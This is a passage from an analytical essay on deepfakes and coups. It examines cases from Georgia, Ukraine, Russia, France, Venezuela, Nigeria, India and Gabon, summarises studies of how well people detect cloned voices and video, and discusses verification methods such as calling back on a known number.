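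The plotters could have tried to discredit the call by saying that a computer had made it. Something similar happened in Georgia two days after the Imedi broadcast, when a recording appeared of two people who seemed to be planning the broadcast. The Human Rights House Foundation describes a man who sounded like Imedi's head, Giorgi Arveladze, saying that "Misha", the usual short form of Saakashvili's first name, did not want a warning beforehand. Arveladze and his deputy, whom people thought they recognised as the woman on the tape, said it was fabricated. One analyst replied that it was close to authentic, because nobody could keep a speaker's natural intonation in a fabricated tape. That argument was reasonable in 2010, but it no longer holds because voice cloning can now reproduce intonation.

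The denial does not seem to have persuaded many people. In a newspaper poll of 406 people later that month, 63 percent thought Saakashvili had been involved in the broadcast, and only 8.7 percent thought he had not. Most of those who suspected him probably had other grounds, such as Arveladze's long friendship with the president. By the same logic, Turks who already opposed the coup would probably have dismissed a claim that Erdoğan's call was fake. Officers looking for an excuse to stay in barracks might have welcomed the claim, but the plotters needed them to come out.

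Generated video could have helped the plotters more by faking a senior general's endorsement. They needed one on television, and they held Akar, who refused to give it. A synthetic Akar would have given their announcement the face and rank that Singh thought it lacked, and the real Akar could not have contradicted it while he was their prisoner. The video would have been less useful if viewers knew that such fakes were possible, because a general's appearance is convincing when he puts himself in danger by making it, and he doesn't do that if someone else fabricates the video.

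## Ukraine 2022 and Russia 2023: synthetic presidents on hacked channels

During Russia's war against Ukraine, hackers have put fake presidents on real news outlets at least twice. In March 2022 a fake Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, and in June 2023 a fake Vladimir Putin told Russians that Ukraine had invaded three border regions. In November 2023, synthetic videos on Telegram showed Ukraine's top general urging his troops to march on Kyiv. As far as anyone knows, humans ran all these operations. The operations were part of a war, and none tried to install a new government immediately. They are therefore evidence about whether soldiers and civilians will act on a synthetic leader's word, but only indirect evidence about coups.

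### The false surrender of March 2022

Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and by the next day its state media were spreading rumours that Zelensky had fled. Zelensky answered that evening with a video of himself in Kyiv's government quarter with the prime minister and other officials (Bergengruen, 2022, *Russia May Be Losing at Its Disinformation Game in Ukraine*).

On 2 March a government communications centre warned the public to expect a synthetic video of Zelensky surrendering, according to CyberScoop's *Zelenskyy deepfake crude, but still might be a harbinger of dangers ahead*. Soldiers were passing the same warning to each other on Telegram that day. In a Facebook post quoted by IFLScience, the centre asked readers to imagine seeing Zelensky surrender on television, then told them that the video would be fake and that they would hardly be able to tell it from a real one.

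Two weeks later, on 16 March, hackers broke into the national television channel Ukraine 24 and the news website Segodnya. According to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), the false message ran on live television only as scrolling text, and the video appeared briefly on the website. The channel's viewers could assume that others were watching too, but they read about the surrender without seeing the president announce it.

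In the video, which lasts about a minute, the fake Zelensky stands at a lectern and says he has decided to "return Donbas", the eastern region that Russia partly controlled. Cluley (2022), in *Deepfake President Zelensky calls on Ukraine to surrender, as TV station hacked*, quotes him advising people to lay down their arms and return to their families. The hackers added in the scrolling text that he had fled Kyiv, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation. These messages presented Ukraine's defeat as complete. A soldier who believed them would have had a reason to stop fighting, whatever she thought of the war, because there is little point in fighting on after everyone else has stopped.

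The Zelenskyy deepfake was poor, and Ukrainians ridiculed it. The lips matched the words passably, but the accent was wrong. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, describe a head set crudely on a pale, motionless body.

The channel soon announced that hackers had broken in, and Zelensky posted a video reply minutes later, according to a WIRED report quoted by Mind Matters (2022). He called the fake a childish provocation and said that the only soldiers he would advise to surrender were the Russians. Published accounts do not give the time when the false text first appeared, so the gap between the fake and the reply is uncertain. A news report by Petrenko (2022), *“Zelenskyy surrender” statement appears on live TV, President reacts*, describes the reply and carries two times, 11:59 and 12:59, so Zelensky had probably replied by 1 p.m.

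Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the video, but users of VKontakte, a large Russian social network, spread it further. Some Russian commenters suggested that Zelensky had posted the surrender himself in desperation and then changed his mind. On this theory both the surrender video and Zelensky's reply were genuine, so proving that the reply was real could not refute it.

Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels admitted that the video was fake but boasted that it had made some Ukrainian troops surrender, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). The channels had good reason to exaggerate, and nobody is known to have confirmed the claim.

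### Warning people in advance

Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, told CyberScoop that this was the best possible case for detecting a deepfake. The video was poorly made, the government had warned of it, the target was famous and the platforms could easily see that it was false. Because these factors were all present at once, we can't tell how much the warning contributed.

Still, there are good reasons to think Ukraine's warning helped. It gave soldiers a reason to discount one particular claim, much as frequent fakes lead a commander to discount every report. Because the warning was also public, a soldier who had seen it on Facebook or Telegram could assume that many of her comrades had too, so she had less reason to fear that they would believe the video and abandon her in the trench.

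The warning did little harm because it was narrow. It would have made soldiers doubt a real surrender announcement, but Zelensky's government had no plans to make one. Telling soldiers to distrust all videos would have been much more damaging, because Zelensky relied on video to show that he was alive and in Kyiv. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, worried that even this fake would make some people wonder whether the president's next appearance was real. Once people know about convincing fakes, anyone can dismiss a real recording as fake, a related problem that Gregory calls the liar's dividend.

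Unlike a counter-broadcast, an advance warning still works if the leader can no longer speak. If a Russian missile had killed Zelensky on 15 March, he could not have replied the next day, but soldiers would still have known to expect a false surrender.

Such a specific warning depends on somebody guessing the false story in advance. At another point in the war, hackers broke into stations belonging to TAVR Media, Ukraine's largest radio group, and announced that Zelensky was in intensive care, according to Detector Media's *Russian hackers infiltrated the airwaves of several Ukrainian radio stations*. A warning about surrender videos would not have prepared listeners for that. The hackers didn't need to imitate the president, and their story would have explained his absence if he failed to appear.

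### Putin's false address of June 2023

On 5 June 2023 several Russian stations broadcast what sounded like an emergency address by Putin. The speaker said that Ukrainian troops, armed by NATO and backed by Washington, had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions at four that morning. He said he had declared martial law there and would sign a decree on general mobilisation later that day. Free Russia Forum's *Radio broadcast “Putin’s address” on mobilization in a number of regions* (2023) adds that he asked residents to evacuate deeper into Russia and obey their local military administrations.

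The best-documented outlet is Mir, a public broadcaster based in Moscow. Euromaidan Press' *Hackers air Putin deepfakes on Russian TV, radio ahead of Ukraine’s counteroffensive* cites the company's account that intruders controlled its airwaves from 12:41 to 13:18. Mir's television channel showed a video version of the fake Putin message. Doak (2023), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, judged the video reasonably well made and thought viewers were unlikely to notice that some of Putin's wrinkles seemed to disappear. Doak also cautioned that nobody had shown that its makers used AI.

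The reach of the address is less clear. Most reports name the Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions, but DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2023) lists Bryansk instead of Rostov. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian radio stations broadcast panicky announcement by Putin* (2023) took its list from Meduza, an independent Russian outlet, which cited anonymous Telegram channels. In Rostov, the regional government and the editor of a station named in social media posts both told the state news agency TASS there had been no hack. Both had an interest in denying an embarrassing breach, but the authorities in Belgorod and Voronezh admitted to one, so the denial may well be true.

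Belgorod officials said the broadcast was a deepfake meant to "sow panic among peaceful Belgorod residents", according to DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023). Voronezh officials said there was no cause for concern. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the messages "utterly fake" and said the authorities had regained control. He spoke hours after the broadcasts, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says Putin Mobilization Announcement Broadcast On Radio Stations Was 'Fake'*. Putin was at the Kremlin that day but seems to have left the denial to Peskov, whereas Zelensky had issued his own.

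### A false invasion next to a real one

The story was much closer to the truth than Imedi's report of an invasion of Georgia had been. On 1 June two groups of Russians fighting on Ukraine's side, the Russian Volunteer Corps and the Freedom of Russia Legion, had announced a new incursion into the Belgorod region. They were targeting the town of Shebekino, which had been shelled daily for over a week. The local authorities had not ordered an evacuation but had urged residents to leave "if needed", according to Global Voices' *The war has spread to the territory of Russia* (2023). Fighting was continuing when the false address went out, and a large Ukrainian counteroffensive was widely expected.

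A resident of Shebekino could therefore have confirmed part of the story herself, since she could hear shells and see her neighbours leaving. She could not have known from this whether a NATO-armed force had invaded three regions. She may also have been waiting for the government to tell her clearly whether to leave. The false address ordered an evacuation, which the real authorities had not done.

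The promise of a decree was also hard to check. The fake Putin said he would sign it later that day, so the lack of a published text wasn't yet evidence against the speech, as it could have been if he had claimed to have signed it already.

The broadcast had little visible effect. Doak found no sign of chaos or mass hysteria. Kyle Walter, a researcher at Logically, saw no mass confusion on the larger Russian Telegram channels, though he thought there could have been panic near the border that was difficult to confirm. Russia restricts reporting on the war, so smaller disturbances might have gone unrecorded. There is no known report of any military unit moving because of the address, but an army at war would be unlikely to disclose such a move.

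The contrast with Georgia is striking because the two broadcasts were similar in length. Imedi's bulletin ran for about half an hour, and Mir's intruders had 37 minutes. The audience may be part of the explanation. Imedi had its main news audience on a Saturday evening, whereas Mir's intruders went on air in the middle of a Monday. People on the Russian border had also been living with shelling for days, and those frightened enough to leave may already have gone.

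Some of them had heard hacked broadcasts before. RFE/RL's *Air War* recounts that regional officials reported interference with radio in Belgorod and elsewhere in southern Russia in February 2023. On 12 June, a week after the Putin fake, stations in the Stavropol and Krasnodar regions broadcast false air-raid sirens and told listeners to take shelter. Repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore a real siren.

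As in Georgia, soldiers who believed the address would have had a reason to defend the country, not to turn against its government.

### A general who calls for a march on Kyiv

The fake videos of General Valerii Zaluzhny, then commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, came much closer to calling for a coup. The first appeared at 8:33 p.m. on 7 November 2023 on a Russian Telegram channel called Radio Trukha, according to Kyiv Post. In it, the fake Zaluzhny accused Zelensky of killing Zaluzhny's aide and planning to kill him too, and blamed the president for the failure of that year's counteroffensive. He told civilians to gather on the Maidan, the square in Kyiv where protests helped bring down a president in 2014, and told troops to abandon their positions and march on the capital.

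Other sources broadly confirm this. Detector Media's *Valerii Zaluzhnyi allegedly announced a “coup d’etat” after his “resignation”* describes him calling people to their cities' main squares and telling the military not to obey "criminal orders of the authorities".

The timing was good because earlier that evening an opposition MP had written on Facebook that the defence minister had asked Zelensky to dismiss Zaluzhny. The MP deleted the post after 20 minutes and called it a mistake, but anyone who had seen it had a reason to expect trouble between the general and the president.

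A second video followed at 2:16 a.m. In it, the fake Zaluzhny complained that the media had, as expected, called his appeal a deepfake. Its makers were trying to turn the denials into evidence for their story. Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi’s Ouster* reports that on 8 November a government centre that tracks disinformation declared the first video a deepfake. DFRLab noted awkward gestures and facial expressions, but also a clear improvement on the previous year's Zelensky fake.

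More realistic footage could not have made up for the choice of channel. Zaluzhny commanded the armed forces and could have ordered brigades to Kyiv through his own headquarters, so an appeal on an obscure Telegram channel was itself a reason to doubt that it came from him. Truthmeter's *Deepfake Video Manipulates that General Zaluzhny Is Preparing a Military Coup* reports that the channel described its own content as humorous. An officer who believed the video could not have known how many others had seen it, and obeying it would have meant abandoning her trenches to the Russians.

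The makers also did not follow Singh's advice to claim that they had already won. The fake general asked troops to begin acting and named no unit that had joined. One other fake did pretend to show support within the army. In it, people claiming to belong to the 117th Territorial Defence Brigade appealed to Zaluzhny to remove the government. The real brigade replied that these people had never been members.

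In early 2024, amid reports that Zelensky was about to dismiss Zaluzhny, Russian Telegram channels circulated another video in which Zaluzhny appeared to urge the army to march on Kyiv and seize power. Its makers had altered a real address from the previous December, according to RBC-Ukraine. Zelensky replaced Zaluzhny soon afterwards, and the army did not march on Kyiv.

### Would a perfect fake have worked?

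Hetzner and Kahn thought in March 2022 that perhaps a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake. That limit no longer holds, so it matters whether the surrender video failed only because it looked bad.

If the deepfake had been flawless, soldiers would have seen two equally convincing Zelenskys, one telling them to surrender on a hacked website and the other telling them to fight on the account where he had been posting for weeks. A soldier who still couldn't decide which to believe would probably have kept fighting, because she was already doing so. Doubt had favoured Hitler in 1944 for much the same reason.

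A real surrender would also have produced orders. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a perfect video left a brigade commander 50 percent sure that Zelensky had given up. If he had, there would have been a 95 percent chance of her own headquarters sending her the order within an hour. After an hour without one, she should have been only about 5 percent sure. To prevent that drop, the deceiver would have had to forge the order too, and get it past the army's checks on who had sent it.

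A perfect fake would have been much more dangerous if Zelensky had been dead or out of contact and the army's communications had been down. But Russia would then already have done most of what the video was meant to achieve.

Impersonation has had more success with small audiences. DFRLab describes a Zoom call in which hackers used doctored footage of a former president, Petro Poroshenko, to talk to members of Ukraine's International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers. The hackers blamed a poor connection for flaws in the picture, and the volunteers agreed with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky. The call embarrassed the volunteers and gave the hackers a recording to leak, but it doesn't show that the volunteers would have left the front if the fake Poroshenko had told them to.

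## France, Venezuela and Nigeria, 2025–2026: synthetic news without a seized channel

From December 2025, people reached millions of viewers with synthetic reports of coups, captured leaders and political generals without seizing any channel. They posted the reports on social media, where other users and the platforms' recommendation systems spread them. Earlier, hackers in Ukraine and Russia had to break into real outlets to show large audiences a fake president.

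### A coup on an invented channel

On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated video announcing a coup in France. He posted it first on TikTok and soon afterwards on Facebook. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025) carries his interview with the news agency AFP. He had found a YouTube course on making AI videos, hoped to earn money from advertising, and turned to fake news because it attracted more traffic.

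The video imitated a live news report. Abo Marq (2025), in *France’s Macron Upset With Facebook*, describes a journalist for a non-existent outlet called Live 24, with the Eiffel Tower, police lights and a helicopter in the background. According to Euronews' *Ein Putsch in Frankreich?* (2025), she cited unofficial information about a coup led by an unnamed colonel and the possible fall of President Emmanuel Macron. Most reports say the video had 12 or 13 million views, though one headline listed in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* says 20 million.

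On Sunday 14 December, an African head of state messaged Macron on Facebook to ask what was going on and say he was very worried, according to heise's *Fake news about coup*. Macron laughed at first, but the video already had about 12 million plays, and he had his staff ask Meta, Facebook's owner, to remove it. Meta refused because the video did not break its rules.

Three days after Macron first heard of the video, it was still online, with a small label warning that the content might be digitally created or altered. Its creator, who had earned seven euros from it, deleted it himself shortly after the newspaper Le Monde telephoned him. The Élysée, the president's office, had said it did not yet know who had made the video, and Macron feared foreign interference in the coming elections. The creator apologised to Le Monde and said he hadn't wanted to get into politics, but he told AFP he had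 no regrets and had made the video partly "to scare people".

### Why 12 million views were not enough

No known report describes any French unit, police force or ministry acting as if a coup had begun. The presidency's only known response that week was to ask for the video's removal and complain about the refusal.

If the 12 million views came from 12 million different people, all in France, and were spread evenly over the five days before the African leader's message, then 100,000 people watched the video each hour. That is roughly one in 700 of France's population of about 68 million. A colonel who saw the video could not have assumed that her colleagues were watching it at the same time. Even after five days, fewer than one in five of them would have seen it. In the model of eleven commanders, she would therefore expect fewer than two of her ten colleagues to have seen the video, let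 alone believed it, and she needs seven to join before she does. The true share was probably lower, since many viewers must have been abroad or watched more than once.

A public view counter shows each viewer that millions of others have watched, but not who they were. A French officer would need to know whether other French officers were among them. The viewers may not have believed the story either, since people also share videos because they are absurd.

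The story gave officers little to act on. It included no orders and did not name any unit that had changed sides, so an officer who wanted to join the winners would not have known whom to call. The reporter said that the colonel "seems to have taken power yesterday", so anyone in Paris could already have looked for consequences, such as soldiers in the streets or changes to television programmes. An officer would also have expected to hear from her own headquarters.

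The same user had posted another fake coup report earlier that month under the name of RFI, France's international radio broadcaster. It drew more than 3 million views before it disappeared, about a quarter as many as the report from the invented channel. A video can evidently spread widely on social media without a trusted name, though it may need one to persuade an officer.

Unlike someone in Paris, the African leader couldn't look outside to see whether anything had changed. If he came from West Africa, where soldiers have taken power in several countries in recent years, he may also have found the story less far-fetched than a Parisian would. He made an easy and sensible check by writing privately to the man who had supposedly been overthrown. If he had issued a public statement of concern instead, French viewers might have taken it for independent evidence, much as Georgians could have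 done when Russian media repeated Imedi's report.

In July 2026 the French government cited the video to justify a new urgent court procedure for removing false information. The bill's impact study, the Sénat's *Étude d'impact* (2026), argues that such a video could do harm "particularly in a context of political or social instability". That is reasonable, since people are less likely to dismiss a report during a crisis. The study adds that existing urgent proceedings can take several weeks, and that a faster procedure for elections applies only in the three months before a vote.

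The new procedure might not have covered this video, however, because it is meant for content spread through massive, deliberate and artificial or automated amplification. As far as anyone knows, the teenager posted the video on his own pages and it became popular without such help. Removal would also be a poor defence against a false claim of a takeover, because officers usually decide within hours and even a ruling the next day would probably be too late.

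### Venezuela: a flood around a true story

In January 2026 United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president whom Juan Guaidó had failed to dislodge in 2019. This time the news was true, but fakes appeared almost immediately. Gooch reports in *Fake AI-generated videos shared by Musk about Venezuela received millions of views* that a man in Spain with fewer than 100 followers on X made a realistic picture of American agents leading Maduro off a plane and posted it within 20 minutes of President Donald Trump's announcement. The mayor of Coral Gables, Florida, was among those who shared it.

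Another synthetic picture showed a soldier posing beside a hooded Maduro. A synthetic video showed Venezuelans on their knees, weeping and thanking Trump. Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted the video, and the original post reached 5.7 million views. Trump posted real footage of a huge crowd at a July 2024 protest against Maduro in Caracas and said it showed people celebrating. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted more than 14 million views on X for seven misleading items.

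This was flooding, although nobody seems to have organised it. Benjamin Dubow, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Gooch that people were filling an information void. The news had broken hours before the 11 a.m. Eastern Time press conference, and in between many people wanted pictures but almost no reliable ones were available.

Dubow also observed that the fakes shared by Musk and the mayor did not convey anything very different from what had happened. This is true of the pictures of Maduro in custody, since he was a prisoner, but less true of the crowd scenes. Some Venezuelans were no doubt delighted, but a fabricated weeping crowd and scenes from an old protest do not show how many were, or whether they were in the streets. Claims about how the country had responded rested partly on these false pictures. A Venezuelan commander wondering whether to resist would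 have cared about both Maduro's capture and the public's response, but there is no known case of one acting on the fakes.

People confirmed that the United States had captured Maduro mainly from who announced it and what followed. The American government had publicly claimed to hold him, and if he were free he could have refuted the claim by appearing anywhere. He did not appear, and a real photograph showed him aboard the warship USS Iwo Jima. Separate checks exposed the fakes. Google's software found an invisible watermark in the picture of Maduro leaving the plane, a BBC journalist traced the weeping crowd to a TikTok account that regularly posted AI videos, and a search for earlier copies identified the 2024 protest. These checks did not show whether the United States had captured Maduro, and someone who learned only that the most famous picture of his arrest was synthetic might have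 concluded that there had been no arrest.

Suppose a commander has 50 clips, only one of them genuine, and needs five minutes to check each. If she checks them in random order, she will take about two hours on average to reach the genuine one, which is long enough that it could decide a coup. But if she knows which broadcaster or colleague to trust, she can ask them instead. The Venezuelan flood also hid less than it might have because most of the popular fakes agreed with the truth. A flood intended to conceal Maduro's capture would have needed believable pictures of him at liberty. The closest example Gooch describes is a deepfake of him breakdancing with Trump, which is unlikely to have persuaded anyone that he was free.

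France saw a similar mixture of real and false pictures in October 2026. Rioters caused severe damage on the fringes of nationwide protests on 17 October, and popular accounts posted synthetic or altered pictures alongside real ones. Clubic's *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées* describes a false picture of an elderly couple in their underwear, whom robbers had supposedly stripped in a Paris square. The picture got nearly a million views on X. Elected politicians and a police union shared some of the false pictures.

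The Straits Times' *Macron slams ‘stupid’ comments based on AI videos by leaders* reports that four days later Macron said such material had led foreign leaders to make "stupid" comments. He was right that some of the scenes had never taken place. But someone soon made a video that showed him talking about AI images in front of footage of real fires and looting. Entrevue's *Macron ridiculisé* presents the video as funny but acknowledges that he had never denied the riots. A leader who truthfully calls some pictures fake can therefore seem to be denying everything, which would seriously hamper a president trying to correct a false report of a coup while real soldiers were in the streets.

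### Generals who said no such thing

In Nigeria, unknown people have used synthetic video to impersonate the Chief of Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), a video that the Defence Headquarters denounced on 9 June 2026 falsely portrayed him, and some versions identified the man on screen as the head of the army instead. On 27 August the headquarters denounced another video, in which the chief, General Olufemi Oluyede, appeared to make partisan political statements. Naija News' *Military Speaks On Viral Video Linking CDS Oluyede To Politics* (2026) quotes the headquarters as calling the armed forces "professional, apolitical and non-partisan".

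Neither video is known to have claimed that the army had taken power. But a presidential election was due in 2027, and a general's apparent support for one side could change what officers expected of each other. iAfrica notes that most earlier Nigerian deepfakes were commercial and appeared to show broadcasters and business figures promoting fraudulent investments or miracle drugs.

iAfrica considers the August response faster and more structured than most on the continent. The headquarters replied in the same week, but nobody has published the time at which the video first appeared, so we can't say whether it took hours or days. The denial was a written statement from the military's spokesman. It listed five official accounts, on Facebook, X, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube, and warned people against spreading the video. It did not announce an investigation.

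The list gives the public an agreed place to look when false clips are plentiful. If Nigerians expect one another to consult the same accounts, a denial there can also come closer to common knowledge than a reply under one copy of the video. But many people will never see the denial. iAfrica cites a Bloomwit Africa forecast that the election would be fought partly in encrypted groups and forwarded voice notes, often in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo before any English version appears. Three of the five accounts also depend on one company, Meta.

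A more basic limitation is that whoever controls the headquarters controls the official accounts. If a real chief of defence staff led a coup, his staff could announce it on all five accounts, and the announcement would be authentic. The list therefore helps much less against a plot from the top, the kind that succeeds most often, than against an outsider with a forged video.

India's army gave a more detailed denial in October 2026. A video showed Lieutenant General Girish Kalia apparently admitting that China had taken control of three areas in the border state of Arunachal Pradesh and that Indian troops there lacked essential supplies. Hindustan Times' *Indian Army debunks deepfake video* reports that the army's fact-checking unit traced the footage to a press briefing on 27 October 2023 in Kupwara, in Jammu and Kashmir, where Kalia had talked about infiltration across a different frontier.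 Somebody had added a cloned voice and altered his lips to match.

This denial was stronger than Nigeria's because readers did not have to trust the army. They could find the 2023 footage, which journalists had reported at the time, and compare it with the altered version. A liar trying to pass off a real confession as fake would struggle to do the same, since he would have to produce an older recording from which it was made. The method works only if the forger has altered existing footage, because a fully generated video has no original to find.

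The fake Kalia presented a loss of territory as already complete, and Russian forces have used the same tactic in Ukraine. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from November that Russian units were using deepfakes to fabricate the capture of towns they did not hold. Defenders inside such a town would know the claim was false, but a neighbouring unit or a headquarters far from the front might have to call them to find out.

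### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend, which Sam Gregory raised after the Zelensky deepfake, is the advantage a person gains by calling real evidence fake. A politician caught on tape could use it to escape blame, and a plotter could use it to discredit a president's counter-broadcast by claiming that the video is AI-generated and the president is dead.

The best-known experiments on the subject are five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). Participants saw reports of real politicians' scandals, and some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. Some of these statements stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others accused opponents of lying. Both kinds raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but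 not reliably among those who had seen it on video.

That is mildly reassuring for a president who relies on video to prove that he is free. But the experiments predate the video generators of 2026, so people may now be more willing to doubt what they see. The experiments also measured voters' opinions of a politician, and an officer choosing sides in a coup has far more to lose by being wrong than a voter does.

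*Benjamin Netanyahu compte ses doigts en public*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, describes a similar doubt about the Israeli prime minister. People watching his press conference of 12 March 2026 thought they saw six fingers on his right hand, and concluded that the video was a deepfake made to hide his death in an Iranian strike. The camera angle and video compression had made an ordinary bulge at the edge of his palm look like an extra finger. A network of 62 fake accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards helped spread the rumour.

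Three days later Netanyahu released a video from a café near Jerusalem in which he held up both hands and invited people to count his fingers. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Reuters matched the interior to older photographs. Sceptics then questioned the coffee in his cup, his ring and the date on a cash register. Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled the video a probable deepfake.

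The café video failed to convince these people, but the Israeli ministers and generals who would have had to act on Netanyahu's death could telephone or meet him. Such doubt would be more dangerous among officers without that access, particularly if someone had also cut their telephone lines.

### Gabon, 2019

In Gabon, doubts about a real presidential video did precede an attempted coup. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia, and his government was slow to admit how ill he was. He was still recovering in Morocco when the government released his New Year's address. He looked stiff and strange in the video, and some of his critics suggested it was a deepfake. Later forensic examinations found no evidence of this.

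Before dawn on 7 January 2019, a small group of soldiers under Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang seized the state radio station in Libreville, Gabon's capital. In their broadcast, they said that Bongo's video address had strengthened doubts about whether he could still do his job. People often cite the episode as a coup that suspicion of a deepfake helped to cause. But a genuine video of a very sick man could raise those doubts just as well as a fake, so we can't tell how much the talk of deepfakes contributed. The government's secrecy about his health probably did more, because it gave people a reason to distrust whatever the government released.

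Doubts about the president did not lead the army to join the plotters either. Obiang called on soldiers and young people to rise up and help him, the sort of appeal Singh advises against. Loyal forces retook the station within hours and arrested him. Bongo stayed in office until August 2023, when the general who commanded his Republican Guard removed him.

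## How targets check a voice, an order or a broadcast

An officer who gets a call from a general announcing a new government will probably first ask herself whether the voice sounds like his. Hitler invited Major Remer to make the same check in 1944. Recent experiments suggest that recognizing a voice is now a weak test, and that watching a video is not much better.

### Judging by ear and eye

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80 percent of the time. They seldom said yes to two different people with similar voices, so they weren't agreeing to everything. Another 300 listeners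 heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices. Listeners therefore mistook a real voice for a clone about a third of the time, which should worry a leader trying to refute a fake.

Listeners did even worse in Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Fifty people in Britain called 58 percent of clones human and 62 percent of real voices human, a gap small enough to be chance. In a repeat with another 50 people, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. Listeners did much better with synthetic voices that did not copy anyone in particular, calling only about 40 percent of them human, but an impersonator has to copy a particular person's voice.

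A commander therefore learns very little from deciding that a voice sounds real. Suppose she starts out thinking that a call is equally likely to be genuine or cloned. If she is as good as the average listener in Barrington's experiment, deciding that the voice sounds real should make her 63 percent sure that it is. On the figures from Lavan's first test of clones, she should be only 52 percent sure.

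Both experiments used strangers' voices. Officers usually know how their general sounds, but this may not help them much in detecting a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers cloned the voice of a university professor the listeners knew. The listeners identified the clone correctly in only 37 percent of cases.

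*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) is the smallest of the experiments but the closest to a deceptive telephone call. In it, 22 people listened to 16 short scam calls and were right 37.5 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The clips used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than people's general ability. The listeners' reasons are more informative. They relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the synthetic clips contained.

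People did somewhat better in older studies. In *Warning*, published in 2023, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the speech clips, and giving them examples of fakes beforehand barely helped. Barrington and colleagues cite other studies in which people were right 70 to 80 percent of the time, but the fakes were made with weaker tools. A meta-analysis of 56 studies, cited by Bhatti and colleagues, concluded that people detect deepfakes inconsistently and often too poorly to be relied on.

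In the 2023 experiment, the average of many listeners' judgements of a clip separated real speech from fake far better than individual listeners did. A group of officers comparing notes might therefore do better than one officer alone, though current clones may be too good for this to work. Software detectors were perfect on speech similar to their training data but often labelled real speech from other sources as fake.

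Results for video are similar. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time and their average confidence was about 64 percent, so as a group they were not very overconfident. But overconfident participants tended to be more willing to share the clips. If officers behave the same way, those who pass on a report may be the ones who judged it least carefully.

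Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 viewers, who correctly judged whether a clip was real or fake 60 percent of the time. The viewers were right only 43 percent of the time on the six clips that a computer had generated entirely from text, and they called 36 percent of the real clips fake.

None of these clips showed a president speaking. Barrington and colleagues mention a large study in which people judged fabricated political speeches correctly at least 80 percent of the time, perhaps because they were familiar with the speakers and noticed when the words were out of character. A synthetic version of a leader has to sound like him and say something the audience can imagine him saying.

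### Planners and the fabricated video

Officers are trained and can usually compare what they see with other reports. A NATO exercise in late 2025 suggests this may not be enough, but the account comes from a company that sells deepfake detection.

Rauschenbach, who heads Reality Defender's public-sector business, describes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* how the company made deepfakes for a group of experienced military planners. The planners had detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored these reports in favour of one fabricated news video, and ordered military action in a fictional region because of it. She blames the combination of deepfakes and time pressure, and recommends automated detection at every level of command.

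She does not give the number of planners, how many of them supported the action, or what a comparison group did without the video. NATO's own reports do not supply these figures. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) lists an experiment that September on how AI influences commanders' decisions, with three companies and eight supporting experts. This was probably part of the same work, but the report gives no results. Its report on the closing event, *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025), covers drones, sea mines and encryption but does not mention deepfakes. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account. It adds that planners are no better than anyone else at detecting deepfakes, but by Rauschenbach's description the exercise did not measure this.

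Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the quality of the fake mattered. The planners might have reacted the same way to old footage with a false caption. They may also have assumed that the organisers of a war exercise wouldn't show them a dramatic video unless they were meant to respond to it. If the account is right, though, the planners could have avoided the mistake without spotting the fake, by asking who had made the video and why the intelligence reports contradicted it.

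### Checking by procedure

A report by the Brookings Institution lists fake orders from military leaders among the wartime uses of deepfakes, and says such tactics will often fail. One likely reason is that armies have long expected enemies to imitate their officers, and have procedures that do not depend on recognising a voice.

The simplest check is to hang up and call back on a number the recipient already has, rather than one the caller supplied. A forger posing as a general may control the incoming call, but the return call goes to the real general's line, so the recipient gets an independent second report. Calling back also requires a working phone network, which Georgians briefly lacked when too many of them called at once.

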